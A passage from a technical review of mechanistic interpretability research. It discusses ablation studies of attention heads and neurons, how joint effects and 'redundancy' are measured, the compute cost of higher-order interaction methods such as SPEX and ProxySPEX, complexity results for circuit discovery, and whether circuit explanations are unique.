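Researchers have also reached different conclusions about attention heads. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, assume that the effects of heads approximately add, and treat interactions as noise. They zero random sets of heads, measure the model's accuracy on a task, and use the results to fit one score per head. In six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, zeroing the five heads with the largest scores often severely reduced performance on the task but had little effect on general ability. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, fell by 60.5 percentage points, while average accuracy on four general benchmarks fell by 1.0.

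This shows that the method finds important heads, but not that their effects add. A comparison of two search methods in the same work tests additivity more directly. One search measures each head's effect in the intact model and takes the top five. The other, a greedy search, picks one head, removes it, and measures the rest again before picking the next. If effects were additive, the two searches would choose the same heads, apart from noise. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, after zeroing the five heads each search chose in a model with 1,024 heads.

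| Task | Intact model only | Greedy search | Additive fit to random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 47.9 | 55.4 | 48.4 |
| Code (MBPP) | 17.0 | 20.0 | 16.0 |
| Swearing | 59.9 | 87.5 | 85.4 |
| Rhyming | 43.4 | 59.3 | 34.5 |

The greedy search found a more damaging set in every case. The differences for mathematics and code are small enough that noise could explain much of them, but noise is less likely to explain those for swearing and rhyming. Some of the non-additivity may come from the metric, because accuracy counts whole answers and therefore has the same kind of threshold as a flip.

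The swearing result also shows that an additive model can use different scores from a circuit graph. Scores fitted to random sets did almost as well as the greedy search, while scores from the intact model did much worse. A fitted score averages a head's effect over many cases where other heads are missing, so it can include effects that don't appear in the intact model.

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) zeroed sets of attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about US history. They then used either an additive model or one with interactions to decide which heads to keep. Heads chosen with the interaction model preserved more accuracy in early, middle and late layers. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, accounted for a larger share of the variation in deeper layers.

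Bair and colleagues compared the two approaches on GSM8K. Their method lowered accuracy by 41.1 points using 300 evaluations, and ProxySPEX lowered it by 41.9 using 500. But they ran ProxySPEX with a tenth of its original budget and on only three layers, so the similar results are weak evidence about the size of interactions. The two approaches also have different goals. Finding the five most important heads requires only that a few large effects stand out. Pruning removes many heads at once, so small interactions are more likely to add up, as they do in the example with 12 neurons.

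### When "redundancy" means the opposite

Disagreement about the size of joint effects is hard to follow because researchers use "redundancy" for opposite results. Butler and colleagues call training examples redundant when their combined influence is less than the sum of their separate influences. This is the right rule for adding things, because once one input to an OR gate has been restored, restoring the second has no further effect.

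For any two components, the interaction calculated from ablation damage has the same size as the interaction calculated from gains but the opposite sign. If one component is a true backup for the other, ablating both therefore does more damage than the sum of the damages from ablating each alone (super-additive damage). Joint damage below that sum suggests an AND gate or two steps on a shared path.

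The name movers and their backups in the IOI circuit fit this rule, with joint damage of almost twice the sum. For the three name movers alone, Gong and colleagues found a ratio of about 0.9, and random sets of heads were roughly additive. Several other works apply the rule for gains to damages:

- *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) analyses a transformer that classifies sprays of particles from physics experiments.
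- Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, study sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy.
- Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, studies a model of gene activity in cells.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) calls it a signature of redundancy when the effect of ablating a group of heads differs from the sum of the effects of ablating each head alone, but heads that form a chain also produce this difference. The table compares the other conventions.

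| Source | Quantity | Two backups | Two links in a chain | Name for joint damage below the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yavuz; Gong and colleagues | Joint damage minus sum | Positive | Negative | Interaction |
| Vaidyanathan and colleagues, for pairs | Joint damage minus sum | Positive | Negative | Serial dependency, for a chain |
| Aghilar and colleagues | Separate scores based on gains | Redundancy | Synergy | Synergy |
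| *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* | Joint damage minus sum | Positive | Negative | Redundancy |
| Jain and colleagues | Joint damage divided by sum | Above 1 | Below 1 | Redundancy |
| Kendiukhov | Joint effect divided by sum, ignoring signs | Above 1 | Below 1 | Redundancy |

In the jet tagger, ablating two first-layer heads separately lowered the logit difference by amounts that sum to 2.24, but ablating both together lowered it by only 0.73. At least one of the separate ablations must have lowered it by 1.12 or more, so ablating the other head too undid some of that damage. Neither a backup nor a simple AND gate explains this. One possible explanation is that later layers work worse when only one of the two heads is missing than when both are.

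The results on sycophancy are harder to interpret because of the metric. Jain and colleagues zeroed heads in Gemma-2-9B and measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after. The ratio of joint to summed effects ranged from 0.16 to 1.74 for six pairs of heads. They describe the heads in the low-ratio pairs as "mutually substitutable backup heads". But KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change in the logits. If two ablations change the logits by $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ and these changes simply add, then

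$$\mathrm{KL}(AB) \approx \mathrm{KL}(A) + \mathrm{KL}(B) + \delta_A^\top F\, \delta_B,$$

where the matrix $F$ depends on the model's original probabilities. For two changes of equal size, the ratio is 2 if they are identical and 0 if they are opposite. All six measured ratios lie between these values, and the divergences were small. The ratios therefore may show only whether two heads push the predictions in the same direction, with no interaction in the logits at all.

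*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) avoids the problem of naming interactions by reporting only their size, as a share of the two separate effects. This share ranged from 7% to 33% for three pairs of an attention head and an MLP layer in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Without the sign, however, a reader can't tell whether one component backs up the other or both lie on the same path.

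### Triple ablations in a single-cell model

Kendiukhov studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on the gene activity of about 100 million single cells. The mapping was exhaustive only for single ablations. Kendiukhov ablated each of the 4,065 active features in layer 5 and recorded significant effects on features in three later layers, which gave 1,393,850 edges. An earlier search that started from 30 features with known biological meanings had found 52,116.

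The test of joint effects was much smaller. It covered eight triplets of features, each with one feature from layer 0, one from layer 5 and one from layer 11. Kendiukhov chose them for their shared or related biological labels, although 8 of the 20 most connected features in layer 5 have no biological label. For each triplet, Kendiukhov ablated every combination of its features in 200 cells and measured the effects on features in layer 17. Of 5,000 effects, 94.1% were sub-additive, 5.8% were additive and seven (0.14%) were super-additive.

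Kendiukhov concludes that each feature carries a redundant copy of the same information, and that no gates in the model need several of these features at once. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because an AND gate produces this same sub-additive damage. The near-absence of super-additive effects is instead evidence against backups within these triplets. Since the features come from successive layers and have related meanings, they may lie on one path, with the first feature acting partly through the others.

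The calculation also exaggerates sub-additivity. It divides the absolute value of the joint effect by the sum of the absolute values of the single effects. If three ablations change a later feature by +2, +2 and −1 and the changes add exactly, the joint effect is 3 but the sum of the absolute values is 5. The ratio is 0.6, so the method counts the effect as sub-additive. Exactly additive effects can never give a ratio above 1.

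The average ratio fell from 0.74 for pairs to 0.59 for triplets. Pair interactions alone would make it fall, though Kendiukhov describes the drop as redundancy deepening with interaction order. Suppose each feature has an effect of 1. A pair ratio of 0.74 then means a joint effect of 1.48 and an interaction of −0.52. With three such pairs and no three-way interaction, the triplet would have an effect of 3 − 1.56 = 1.44, a ratio of 0.48. The observed ratio of 0.59 corresponds to an effect of 1.77, so the three-way interaction would be +0.33.

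### Interactions between edges

Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, study interactions between edges instead of components. Suppose two edges enter the same input of a component, and patching them changes that input by $\Delta m_1$ and $\Delta m_2$. If $L$ is the task metric as a function of this input, a derivation like the one for INT gives

$$I(e_1, e_2) \approx \Delta m_1^\top\, Q\, \Delta m_2,$$

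where $Q$ is the Hessian of $L$ at the clean input. The error shrinks with the cube of the size of the changes. The approximation requires a smooth metric, so it doesn't apply at the point where a ReLU switches on or to a metric that records only flips. Tan and colleagues define an effect as the patched value minus the clean value. When a higher metric is better, their interactions therefore have the opposite sign to those based on damage, and two backups get a negative value.

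They then trained a graph neural network to predict which edges belong to a circuit. The network lets related edges exchange information before it scores them, a process called message passing. After training on 25 models with known circuits, it scored the edges of 16 new ones. The median AUC was 0.946, compared with 0.926 without message passing.

This small drop in AUROC is weak evidence that edges can be judged separately, because other measures fell further. The median circuit contains only 5.7% of the edges, so AUROC can stay high even when many of the top-ranked edges are wrong. Removing message passing lowered median precision (the share of chosen edges that were correct) from 0.534 to 0.381 when the predicted circuit could be no larger than the true one. AUROC fell from 0.945 to 0.858 in an alternative calculation that used every possible cut-off and selected a different version of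 the network.

None of these figures measures the size of interactions. Message passing also gives the network other information about an edge's surroundings, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that interactions may not be the only reason it helps. The test models are also unusual, because researchers built them by training new transformers to carry out the same computations as Tracr models. Interactions were mostly absent from the Tracr models and may be weak in the new ones too. EAP-IG, which gives each edge a single score, had the highest median AUROC in the main comparison. Single scores therefore work well for finding these circuits, but the result may not carry over to ordinary language models.

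### Why the measurements disagree

One reason is the size of the components. In the formula for edges, the interaction is proportional to both changes. If each of two heads consists of ten equal parts, an interaction of −0.2 between the heads becomes 100 interactions of −0.002 between their parts. The total is the same, but each interaction is now below a typical noise floor. The neurons Yavuz studied could therefore seem almost independent even if larger components in the same models interact strongly.

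Replacement values and comparison prompts determine how far an intervention moves the network. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found much larger interactions when the two prompts differed more. In Yavuz's capital questions, replacing activations with zeros and replacing them with values from other questions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same neurons. The jet tagger study, Jain and colleagues, Bair and colleagues, and Butler and colleagues all used zeros, so their results may not hold for other replacement values.

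The results may differ mainly because of how the components were selected. Yavuz chose neurons that have effects on their own, while Gong and colleagues studied heads already known to replace one another. Both results can be right if all but a few sets of components have nearly additive effects. Joint effects would then be small on average, even though edge scores would be badly wrong for a particular backup component.

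A single experiment on GPT-2 small could separate these causes. Researchers could take 12 heads from the IOI circuit, including the name movers and the two backups that interact with them most, and measure the logit difference for all 4,096 subsets in high-precision arithmetic. They could then change one part of the design at a time:

- **Replacement value:** use zeros, averages, values from a similar prompt and values from a distant one on the same heads.
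- **Component size:** divide each head's output into slices and test whether the interactions between slices add up to those between whole heads.
- **Selection:** repeat the measurements with the 12 heads that have the largest individual effects, and with random heads from the same layers.
- **Metric:** calculate the logit difference, the KL divergence and whether the answer flips from the same runs.

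For each version of the experiment, researchers could report how much of the variation comes from single effects, pairs and larger sets, alongside the variation between repeated runs. If the name movers and their backups interact strongly when the replacement values come from distant prompts but not when they come from similar ones, the disagreement is mainly about how far an intervention should move the network. If the interaction persists with every replacement value but seems to vanish when the heads are divided into slices, the neuron studies have underestimated joint effects by looking at pairs of units that are too small.

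## What higher-order analysis costs to compute

A researcher can measure all 4,096 subsets of twelve components, but no computer could measure all $2^{144}$ subsets of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small. The number of interactions of a fixed order grows more slowly with the number of components, but it also soon becomes large.

| Components | Pairs | Triples | All subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 neurons | 66 | 220 | 4,096 |
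| 144 heads (GPT-2 small) | 10,296 | 487,344 | $2 \times 10^{43}$ |
| 1,024 heads (Llama-3.1-8B) | 523,776 | 178 million | $2 \times 10^{308}$ |
| 10 million learned features | $5 \times 10^{13}$ | $1.7 \times 10^{20}$ | about $10^{3{,}010{,}300}$ |

The exhaustive experiments on language models described so far stopped at ten heads and at groups of 12 neurons. Butler and colleagues needed about 1.7 seconds to test one ablation of Llama-3.1-8B on 120 questions, using one H100 graphics processor. At that speed, testing every subset of a set of 12 components would take two hours. A set of 20 would take three weeks, and a set of 30 would take 58 years. Ablating every pair of the model's 1,024 heads would take ten days, and every triple almost ten years.

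For learned features, the number of combinations depends on how many features are active. Suppose a prompt has 20 tokens and each activates 100 features in one layer. These 2,000 features form 2 million pairs and 1.3 billion triples. At the same speed per question, testing all the pairs takes eight hours and testing all the triples takes seven months, for one layer and one prompt. Larger models take longer. Even for the pairs, a list of 2 million interactions is too long for anyone to read.

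### Shortcuts and what they assume

The simplest shortcut is to measure only low-order interactions. Ablating every head and every pair of heads in GPT-2 small takes 10,440 runs per prompt, but the results fully describe the network only if there are no interactions among three or more heads.

Second derivatives further reduce the computation needed for pairs. The formulas for INT and for interactions between edges both multiply two changes by a matrix of second derivatives. A standard technique, the Hessian-vector product, estimates one component's interactions with all the others using about as much computation as a few ordinary runs. About 144 such calculations therefore cover all 10,296 pairs of heads. The estimate assumes that an ablation behaves like a small change, which is a poor assumption for backups. An ideal OR gate is flat around the point where both inputs are on, so all its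 derivatives there are zero, and so is the estimated interaction.

Researchers can also group components before measuring them. If each layer's 12 heads count as one component, GPT-2 small again has 12 components and 4,096 subsets. The interaction between two groups is then the sum of all interactions that include at least one member of each, so positive and negative ones can cancel. Grouping also hides interactions within a group, such as any between the name mover L10H0 and the backup L10H2 when heads are grouped by layer.

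Conditioning on a set of heads, as Gong and colleagues do with the name movers, takes only two runs per candidate head, but it requires knowing the set in advance.

### Recovering a few large interactions

Another approach is to assume that most interactions are close to zero and search for the few that aren't, without testing every candidate. Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024) developed an algorithm for this in *Learning to Understand*. It is based on the Möbius transform, the same construction as the general interaction formula. They apply the transform to the output when a set of inputs is kept, whereas $I(T)$ uses the damage when a set is ablated.

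Suppose, for example, that a model has four components, A to D. Keeping both A and C adds 3 to the output, keeping B adds 2, and nothing else affects the output. The researcher keeps C and D throughout and varies only A and B. The output is 0 with neither, 3 with A, 2 with B and 5 with both. The Möbius transform of these outputs gives 3 for A, 2 for B and 0 for the pair.

The 3 is the total for all interactions that include A but not B, with or without C and D. To find out which interaction produces the 3, the researcher repeats the four runs with C removed, and the 3 becomes 0. With D removed instead, it stays at 3. The interaction therefore includes C but not D. The 2 for B doesn't change in either case, so B acts alone.

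This takes 12 of the 16 possible runs, but the saving grows quickly with the number of components. When two interactions fall into the same total, the algorithm varies a different selection of components to isolate one of them, then subtracts it from the shared total.

With $K$ non-zero interactions among $n$ components, the number of runs grows in proportion to $Kn$. If no interaction has more than $t$ members, the number of runs grows as $K t \log n$, because the algorithm can remove several components at once. The idea comes from group testing, which Dorfman proposed for finding soldiers with syphilis by pooling blood samples. Both results hold in the limit of many components and assume that the non-zero interactions are scattered at random.

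To check whether real models have few large interactions, Kang, Erginbas and colleagues calculated the full transform for three small models with about 20 inputs each. A few thousand of the roughly one million coefficients reproduced each model's outputs almost perfectly, and most of those coefficients had low order.

### SPEX

A year later, several of the same researchers reported that the Möbius algorithm fails in practice because it amplifies noise. An interaction of order $t$ adds and subtracts $2^t$ measurements. If each has an independent error of size $\sigma$, the interaction has an error of $2^{t/2}\sigma$, which is $5.7\sigma$ for five components. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, therefore replaced the Möbius transform with a Fourier transform. If $f(S)$ is the output when the set $S$ is kept, the coefficient for a set $T$ is

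$$F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_{S} (-1)^{|S \cap T|} f(S).$$

This is an average over all subsets, so errors tend to cancel. The algorithm estimates the large coefficients from a small sample of subsets:

1. It chooses 256 subsets according to a random pattern. The transform of their outputs sorts all the coefficients into 256 bins and gives the total for each bin.
2. It repeats the runs after switching certain components, so that those it had kept are removed and those it had removed are kept. This reverses the sign of a coefficient if an odd number of the set's members were switched. If a bin contains only one large coefficient, the pattern of sign changes identifies the set. The switches follow an error-correcting code, so the algorithm can still identify the set if noise corrupts some of the signs.
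3. It subtracts the coefficients it has found from the other bins and looks again for bins with only one left.

It does this with three different random patterns. The total number of model runs is about $3 \times 256 \times 5 \log_2 n$, where the 5 is roughly the largest order the code can identify. For 144 components, this is about 27,500 runs, compared with 499 million possible interactions of order one to five.

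The tradeoff is that SPEX can find only a limited number of interactions, because each of its 768 bins can reveal at most one coefficient. If every pair of heads in GPT-2 small had a small interaction, SPEX would miss at least 93% of them. Yavuz's neurons may have many small interactions of this kind.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on prompts with up to about 1,000 parts, such as words or sentences. In one case with 128 sentences, the largest three-way interaction joined exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. But these experiments removed parts of the input, not components of the network.

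### ProxySPEX

ProxySPEX, from Butler and colleagues, cuts the number of runs about tenfold by also assuming that large interactions are hierarchical, meaning that if a set has a large coefficient, the sets formed by dropping one member usually do too. This was true in over 80% of cases for two models, again for interactions between inputs.

The method keeps random subsets of the components, records the outputs and fits gradient-boosted decision trees to those outputs. Each tree is small and corrects the errors of those before it. The method can then calculate the Fourier coefficients of the fitted trees exactly, without running the model again. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set.

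Of these three methods, only ProxySPEX has results for internal components. Butler and colleagues applied it to three adjacent layers (96 heads) of Llama-3.1-8B at a time, using 5,000 random subsets, which took about 2.5 hours. But 96 heads have only 4,560 pairs, so ablating each pair directly would have taken about as long. ProxySPEX saves time at higher orders, since 96 heads have 142,880 triples, and it would also save time with more heads. At the same ratio of runs to $n \log n$, all 1,024 heads would take about 82,000 runs, or a day and a half, compared with ten days to ablate every pair.

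ProxySPEX can find a three-way OR, which Bleher's search can't, because hierarchy means something different in the two methods. In the Fourier transform of a three-way OR, each individual component and each pair has a coefficient as large as the triple's. The random subsets often leave out two of the three components, and the remaining one then changes the output. ProxySPEX is likely to miss three-way parity, where no individual component or pair has a nonzero coefficient to guide the trees. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the method does worse when interactions are not hierarchical.

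Random subsets also have a drawback, since they mostly describe a badly damaged network, with 48 of the 96 heads missing on average. A behaviour with ten interchangeable supports would fail in only about five of the 5,000 runs, so there would be little evidence that those supports exist.

### How many interactions count as few

Whether a network has few interactions also depends on which transform the researcher uses. The table gives the number of non-zero terms for a function of ten components that are all on in the clean run. The Fourier column includes the constant term.

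| Function | Möbius, ablated sets | Möbius, kept sets | Fourier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| AND | 1,023 | 1 | 1,024 |
| OR | 1 | 1,023 | 1,024 |
| Parity | 1,023 | 1,023 | 2 |

A ten-way OR has one interaction when measured by ablation, but 1,023 when measured by what each set of components contributes if kept. Sparse recovery could therefore be easy in one form and impossible in the other for the same network. The ablation form is more promising for circuits with many backups, but worse for long chains of components that all depend on one another.

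Some of the Fourier terms in the table are tiny, so an approximation can often leave them out. But an approximation that is accurate on average may be wrong in the case that matters. For example, a constant output of 1 matches a ten-way OR on all of the 1,024 subsets except the one where the behaviour disappears.

### Ordinary circuits are hard to find too

Comparing the compute needed for an exact list of interactions with that needed for an approximate circuit graph would be unfair. Edge attribution patching scores all 32,000 edges of GPT-2 small in three passes, but it doesn't guarantee that the resulting circuit is the smallest, or even that it works. Interactions can also be estimated. Second derivatives could estimate the interactions between all 512 million pairs of edges in about 32,000 calculations, roughly the number of runs that ACDC uses to test the edges one at a time.

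Exact answers take a lot of computation for both circuit graphs and higher-order models. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how hard it is to answer various questions about multi-layer perceptrons, which are networks like a transformer's MLP layers. The table gives the paper's results for a single input. "Polynomial" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. No algorithm can achieve this for the NP-complete, NP-hard or coNP-complete questions unless P = NP, which most researchers doubt.

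| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Can a circuit of at most $u$ neurons produce the network's output by itself? | NP-complete |
| Is there a set of at most $u$ neurons whose ablation changes the output? | NP-complete |
| Can patching at most $k$ neurons give other inputs the same output as this one? | NP-complete |
| Do at most $k$ neurons include a member of every circuit that works by itself? | NP-hard |
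| Does the output survive the removal of any $k$ neurons from a set $H$? | coNP-complete, but feasible if $H$ is small |
| Which circuit works by itself and has at least one neuron known to be essential? | Polynomial |
| Which neurons respond to one group of inputs but not to another? | Polynomial |

The proof for the first question starts from an NP-hard problem, deciding whether a group of people includes $k$ who all know each other. Adolfi and colleagues build a network with one neuron for each person and one for each pair of acquaintances. An acquaintance neuron is active only if the neurons for both people are. The output neuron is active if the number of active acquaintance neurons is at least $k(k-1)/2$, the number of pairs among $k$ people. A working circuit needs at least $k$ person neurons, and one with exactly $k$ exists only if those $k$ people all know each other. Counting connections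 instead of neurons gives the same result, so the smallest edge circuit is just as hard to find.

Each acquaintance neuron in this network is an AND gate. If every component added its own amount to the output, the researcher could find the smallest circuit by taking the largest contributions first until the output was high enough. The ordinary problem of finding the smallest circuit is hard because of joint effects, which remain even when the answer is drawn as an ordinary graph.

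Adolfi and colleagues also asked whether the small size of useful circuits makes these questions easier to answer. Checking every set of $k$ components takes about $n^k$ runs. An algorithm whose time grew as $2^k n$ would be far better, because the exponential part would depend only on the small number $k$. They show that several of these questions, including the one about ablation, have no algorithm of this general kind unless the complexity classes FPT and W[1] are equal. The question about removing neurons from $H$ is an exception if $H$ itself is small, because a researcher can then test every subset of it. The exhaustive experiments on ten heads and 12 neurons take much the same approach.

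The NP-hardness results require only that P and NP differ, and the results about small circuits require only that FPT and W[1] differ. None of these results requires the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how long it takes to solve the logic problem 3-SAT.

These are worst-case results, so a trained network could be easier to analyze than the networks in the proofs. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, since current methods often find circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary. They suggest translating the NP-complete questions into logic problems, for which good general-purpose solvers exist. They also point out that ACDC, because it runs in polynomial time, is unlikely to find minimal circuits in general but is well suited to finding circuits with at least one essential part.

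### Circuits with guarantees

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, February 2026) showed how much computation provable guarantees require for small image networks. Its method removes components one at a time, as ACDC does, but checks each removal with a verifier instead of sample inputs. The verifier bounds how far the outputs of the full network and the candidate circuit can differ when both receive the same input. The method allows a removal only if the difference stays within a tolerance for every input in a small region around the samples. Another version of the check covers a continuous range of replacement values for the removed components.

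| Images | Components | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the input region | Time with guarantee for inputs | Time with guarantee for replacement values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runways | 8 filters | 9.5% | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 19.2% | 10 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 27.6% | 17 minutes | 48 minutes |
| Everyday objects | 72 filters | 46.5% | 50 minutes | 90 minutes |

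The same search with sample inputs took less than a second per circuit and found circuits of similar size, but most of them failed somewhere in the region. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) found a similar gap between testing sample inputs and checking all of them. A digit classifier kept its predictions on 510 test images with only 11 of 16 image blocks, but needed 15 to keep them on every permitted image. Simas could check all $4^{16}$ images because the classifier was a decision tree, whose branches divide them into a manageable number of cases. Transformers can't be checked this way. The largest network that Hadad and colleagues tested had half as many components as GPT-2 small has heads.

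Joint effects also make it hard to guarantee that a circuit is as small as possible. Hadad and colleagues give an example in which six components compute $x_2$, $x_1$, $x_1$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$ and 0, where $\oplus$ is exclusive or. The output is the exclusive or of all six, which equals $x_2$. A circuit with the first three components gives the right output, and removing any one of them breaks it. But removing the second and third together leaves a working circuit, because their outputs cancel. A search that removes one component at a time until no single removal is possible can therefore miss a smaller circuit.

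This can't happen if adding components never breaks a working circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that adding components never breaks a circuit that passes their strictest check if, among other conditions, the components' possible activations can occur in every combination. Redundant components violate that condition. For example, if two neurons can each be 0 or 1 but always have the same value, one can't be 0 while the other is 1.

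Even with this property, a circuit that can't lose any of its parts may still be larger than a completely different one. To find the smallest, Hadad and colleagues look for blocking sets, which are sets of components whose removal from the full network breaks the behaviour. In a two-way OR, the inputs form a blocking set only as a pair. The smallest working circuit is the smallest set of components that includes at least one member of every blocking set. Finding every blocking set could mean testing every subset of the network, so in their experiments on the 31-neuron network they tested only sets of up to three neurons, at most 4,991 removals. This misses any redundancy among four or more neurons, so the result is only a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit. In some runs, the one-at-a-time search found a circuit of exactly that size, which proves that no smaller one exists.

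## Whether the evidence picks out a single model

In statistics, a model is identifiable if ideal data would fit only one setting of its parameters. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to explanations of neural networks. An explanation is identifiable if no other explanation meets the same criteria. Researchers already have all the network's weights, so the question is whether experiments single out one simplified account of it.

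The evidence often fits more than one circuit graph, because several different circuits can each reproduce the behaviour. A complete list of interactions can describe these circuits together, but the list changes when researchers choose different replacement values or different components.

### Counting explanations in small networks

Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to try every possible circuit. One network computed the exclusive or of two inputs with two hidden layers of three neurons each. For each candidate circuit, they deleted everything else and checked whether the remaining parts still gave the right answers, and 85 circuits did so perfectly.

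They then tried to read each neuron as a logic gate. For example, a neuron that adds two binary inputs has an activation of 0, 1 or 2. If only 0 counts as "off", the neuron is an OR gate, and if 0 and 1 both count as "off", it is an AND gate. A reading was valid if the gates fitted together throughout the circuit. The perfect circuits had an average of 535.8 valid readings each, or 45,543 in total.

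Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for exclusive or and searching for neurons that responded to interventions in the same way as each algorithm's variables. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to four gates.

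The circuit counts come from a lenient test, which only required a circuit to give the right answers by itself. The completeness test that Wang and colleagues used for the IOI circuit also compares how the circuit and the full model behave when the same components are removed from both, and many of the 85 circuits would probably fail it. The 159 algorithm matches are harder to dismiss because they had already passed an intervention-based test.

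Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation must be unique. Several explanations may be acceptable if each helps people predict and control the network. Physicists likewise use two formulations of classical mechanics that make identical predictions.

### Rival circuits without joint effects

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but rival circuits exist there too. Yavuz found disjoint sets of neurons that could each flip a model's answer. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a task can have several faithful circuits with little overlap. There are so many possible circuits that some must produce nearly the same result.

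A simplified version of the argument uses 30 edges that each add between −1 and 1 to the output. These edges have about 1.07 billion subsets, and every subset's total lies between −30 and 30. If we divide that range into 600,000 steps of 0.0001, each step contains an average of about 1,800 subsets. Subsets in the same step have almost the same effect, so they lead to the same answer unless the model's top answers were nearly tied.

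These rival models arise even though all the effects are additive. The full list of 30 edge scores is unique, and the ambiguity appears only when a researcher keeps some edges and discards the rest. Reporting all the scores would remove the ambiguity, whereas adding hyperedges would not.

### Seventy-five circuits for copying

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether different circuits imply different mechanisms. They used a copying task in which a model that sees A B C D and later A B C should continue with D. They sorted words into four bands by frequency in the training data and added a control set drawn from all four. They ran ACDC three times for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

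In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared on average 37% of their combined edges, and two from the same band shared only 39%, so most of the variation came from repeating the search with new samples.

To compare what the circuits do, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges that appeared in all five conditions and added edges that appeared in only one. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on the condition they came from and by 0.733 on the others. The same number of random edges raised it by 0.010. The edges that seemed specific to one condition therefore helped with all words almost equally.

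They also swapped activations between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped-in activation at least 94% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because the swaps worked best in late layers, where the activation may already contain the answer regardless of how the model computed it.

A control experiment showed that the method can detect a real difference. The researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorised answer after another. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. Circuits for the two rules shared only 21% of their edges, and the edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

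Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that ACDC samples from a class of interchangeable circuits, so a single circuit doesn't identify the mechanism. But the circuits aren't perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92% accuracy on more common words, while circuits from the two more common bands reached only 72% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this difference to the circuits for rare words being larger.

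Other studies have found circuits that can't replace one another, including *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which varied seven choices in the analysis. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), circuits for variants of the same task sometimes shared few edges and transferred poorly, which suggests that different mechanisms handled the variants. Researchers therefore need to test whether circuits transfer in each case.

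### Consensus circuits

One response is to keep only the edges that appear across many analyses. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) computes an attribution graph once, prunes it at several thresholds, and keeps the edges that remain every time. Parekh tested the method on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B.

| Graph from one run | Edges | Share of influence on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest pruned graph | 625 | 78% |
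| Middle pruned graph | 6,917 | 88% |
| Largest pruned graph | 25,478 | 93% |
| Union of the three | 25,478 | 93% |
| Consensus of the three | 625 | 78% |

The consensus is about 40 times smaller than the union, but in this run it is identical to the smallest of the three graphs, which the most severe pruning produced. Every consensus edge must be in that graph, and both have 625 edges. With 25 settings, the consensus shrank to 180 edges and 72% of the influence, so even the "stable" core depends on which settings the researcher includes.

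Parekh also tested whether the consensus matters causally, by damaging activations and then restoring some of them. Restoring consensus positions worked better than restoring random ones on 18 of 20 prompts when the activations had been set to zero, but on only 12 of 20 when they had been replaced with values from other prompts.

All the settings prune the same graph, so the method doesn't cover other sources of variation. *Certified Circuits* (2026) points out that replacing examples with equivalent ones can change a circuit substantially, and offers stability guarantees as a remedy.

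A strict consensus, which keeps only the edges found in every search, also drops edges that can substitute for each other. If half of the searches keep edge A and the other half keep its substitute B, the consensus includes neither. In the largest copying model, the edges found in all five conditions reached only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Including edges found in at least three conditions closed almost the entire gap.

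### One interaction list for several circuits

Interactions can record such alternatives. Suppose a behaviour needs component A and at least one of B and C. Then {A, B} and {A, C} are both minimal working circuits. Their consensus, {A}, doesn't work on its own, and their union includes all three components but doesn't show that B and C can replace each other.

Ablating A does 1 unit of damage, as does ablating B and C together, while ablating B or C alone does none. The general formula then gives

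$$I(A) = 1, \qquad I(BC) = 1, \qquad I(ABC) = -1,$$

and 0 for every other set. The positive interaction between B and C is the OR link, and the negative triple term prevents double counting, since losing A already removes the whole output. A researcher can work out both circuits from these three numbers.

Once the components, replacement values, prompts and metric are fixed, the list of terms is unique. The damage from ablating each component alone gives that component's term, the damage from ablating each pair then determines the pair's term, and so on up to the full set. The researcher has to measure joint ablations because scores from the intact model don't reveal dormant backups. If the researcher has measured only single and pairwise ablations, any value of $I(ABC)$ fits the data.

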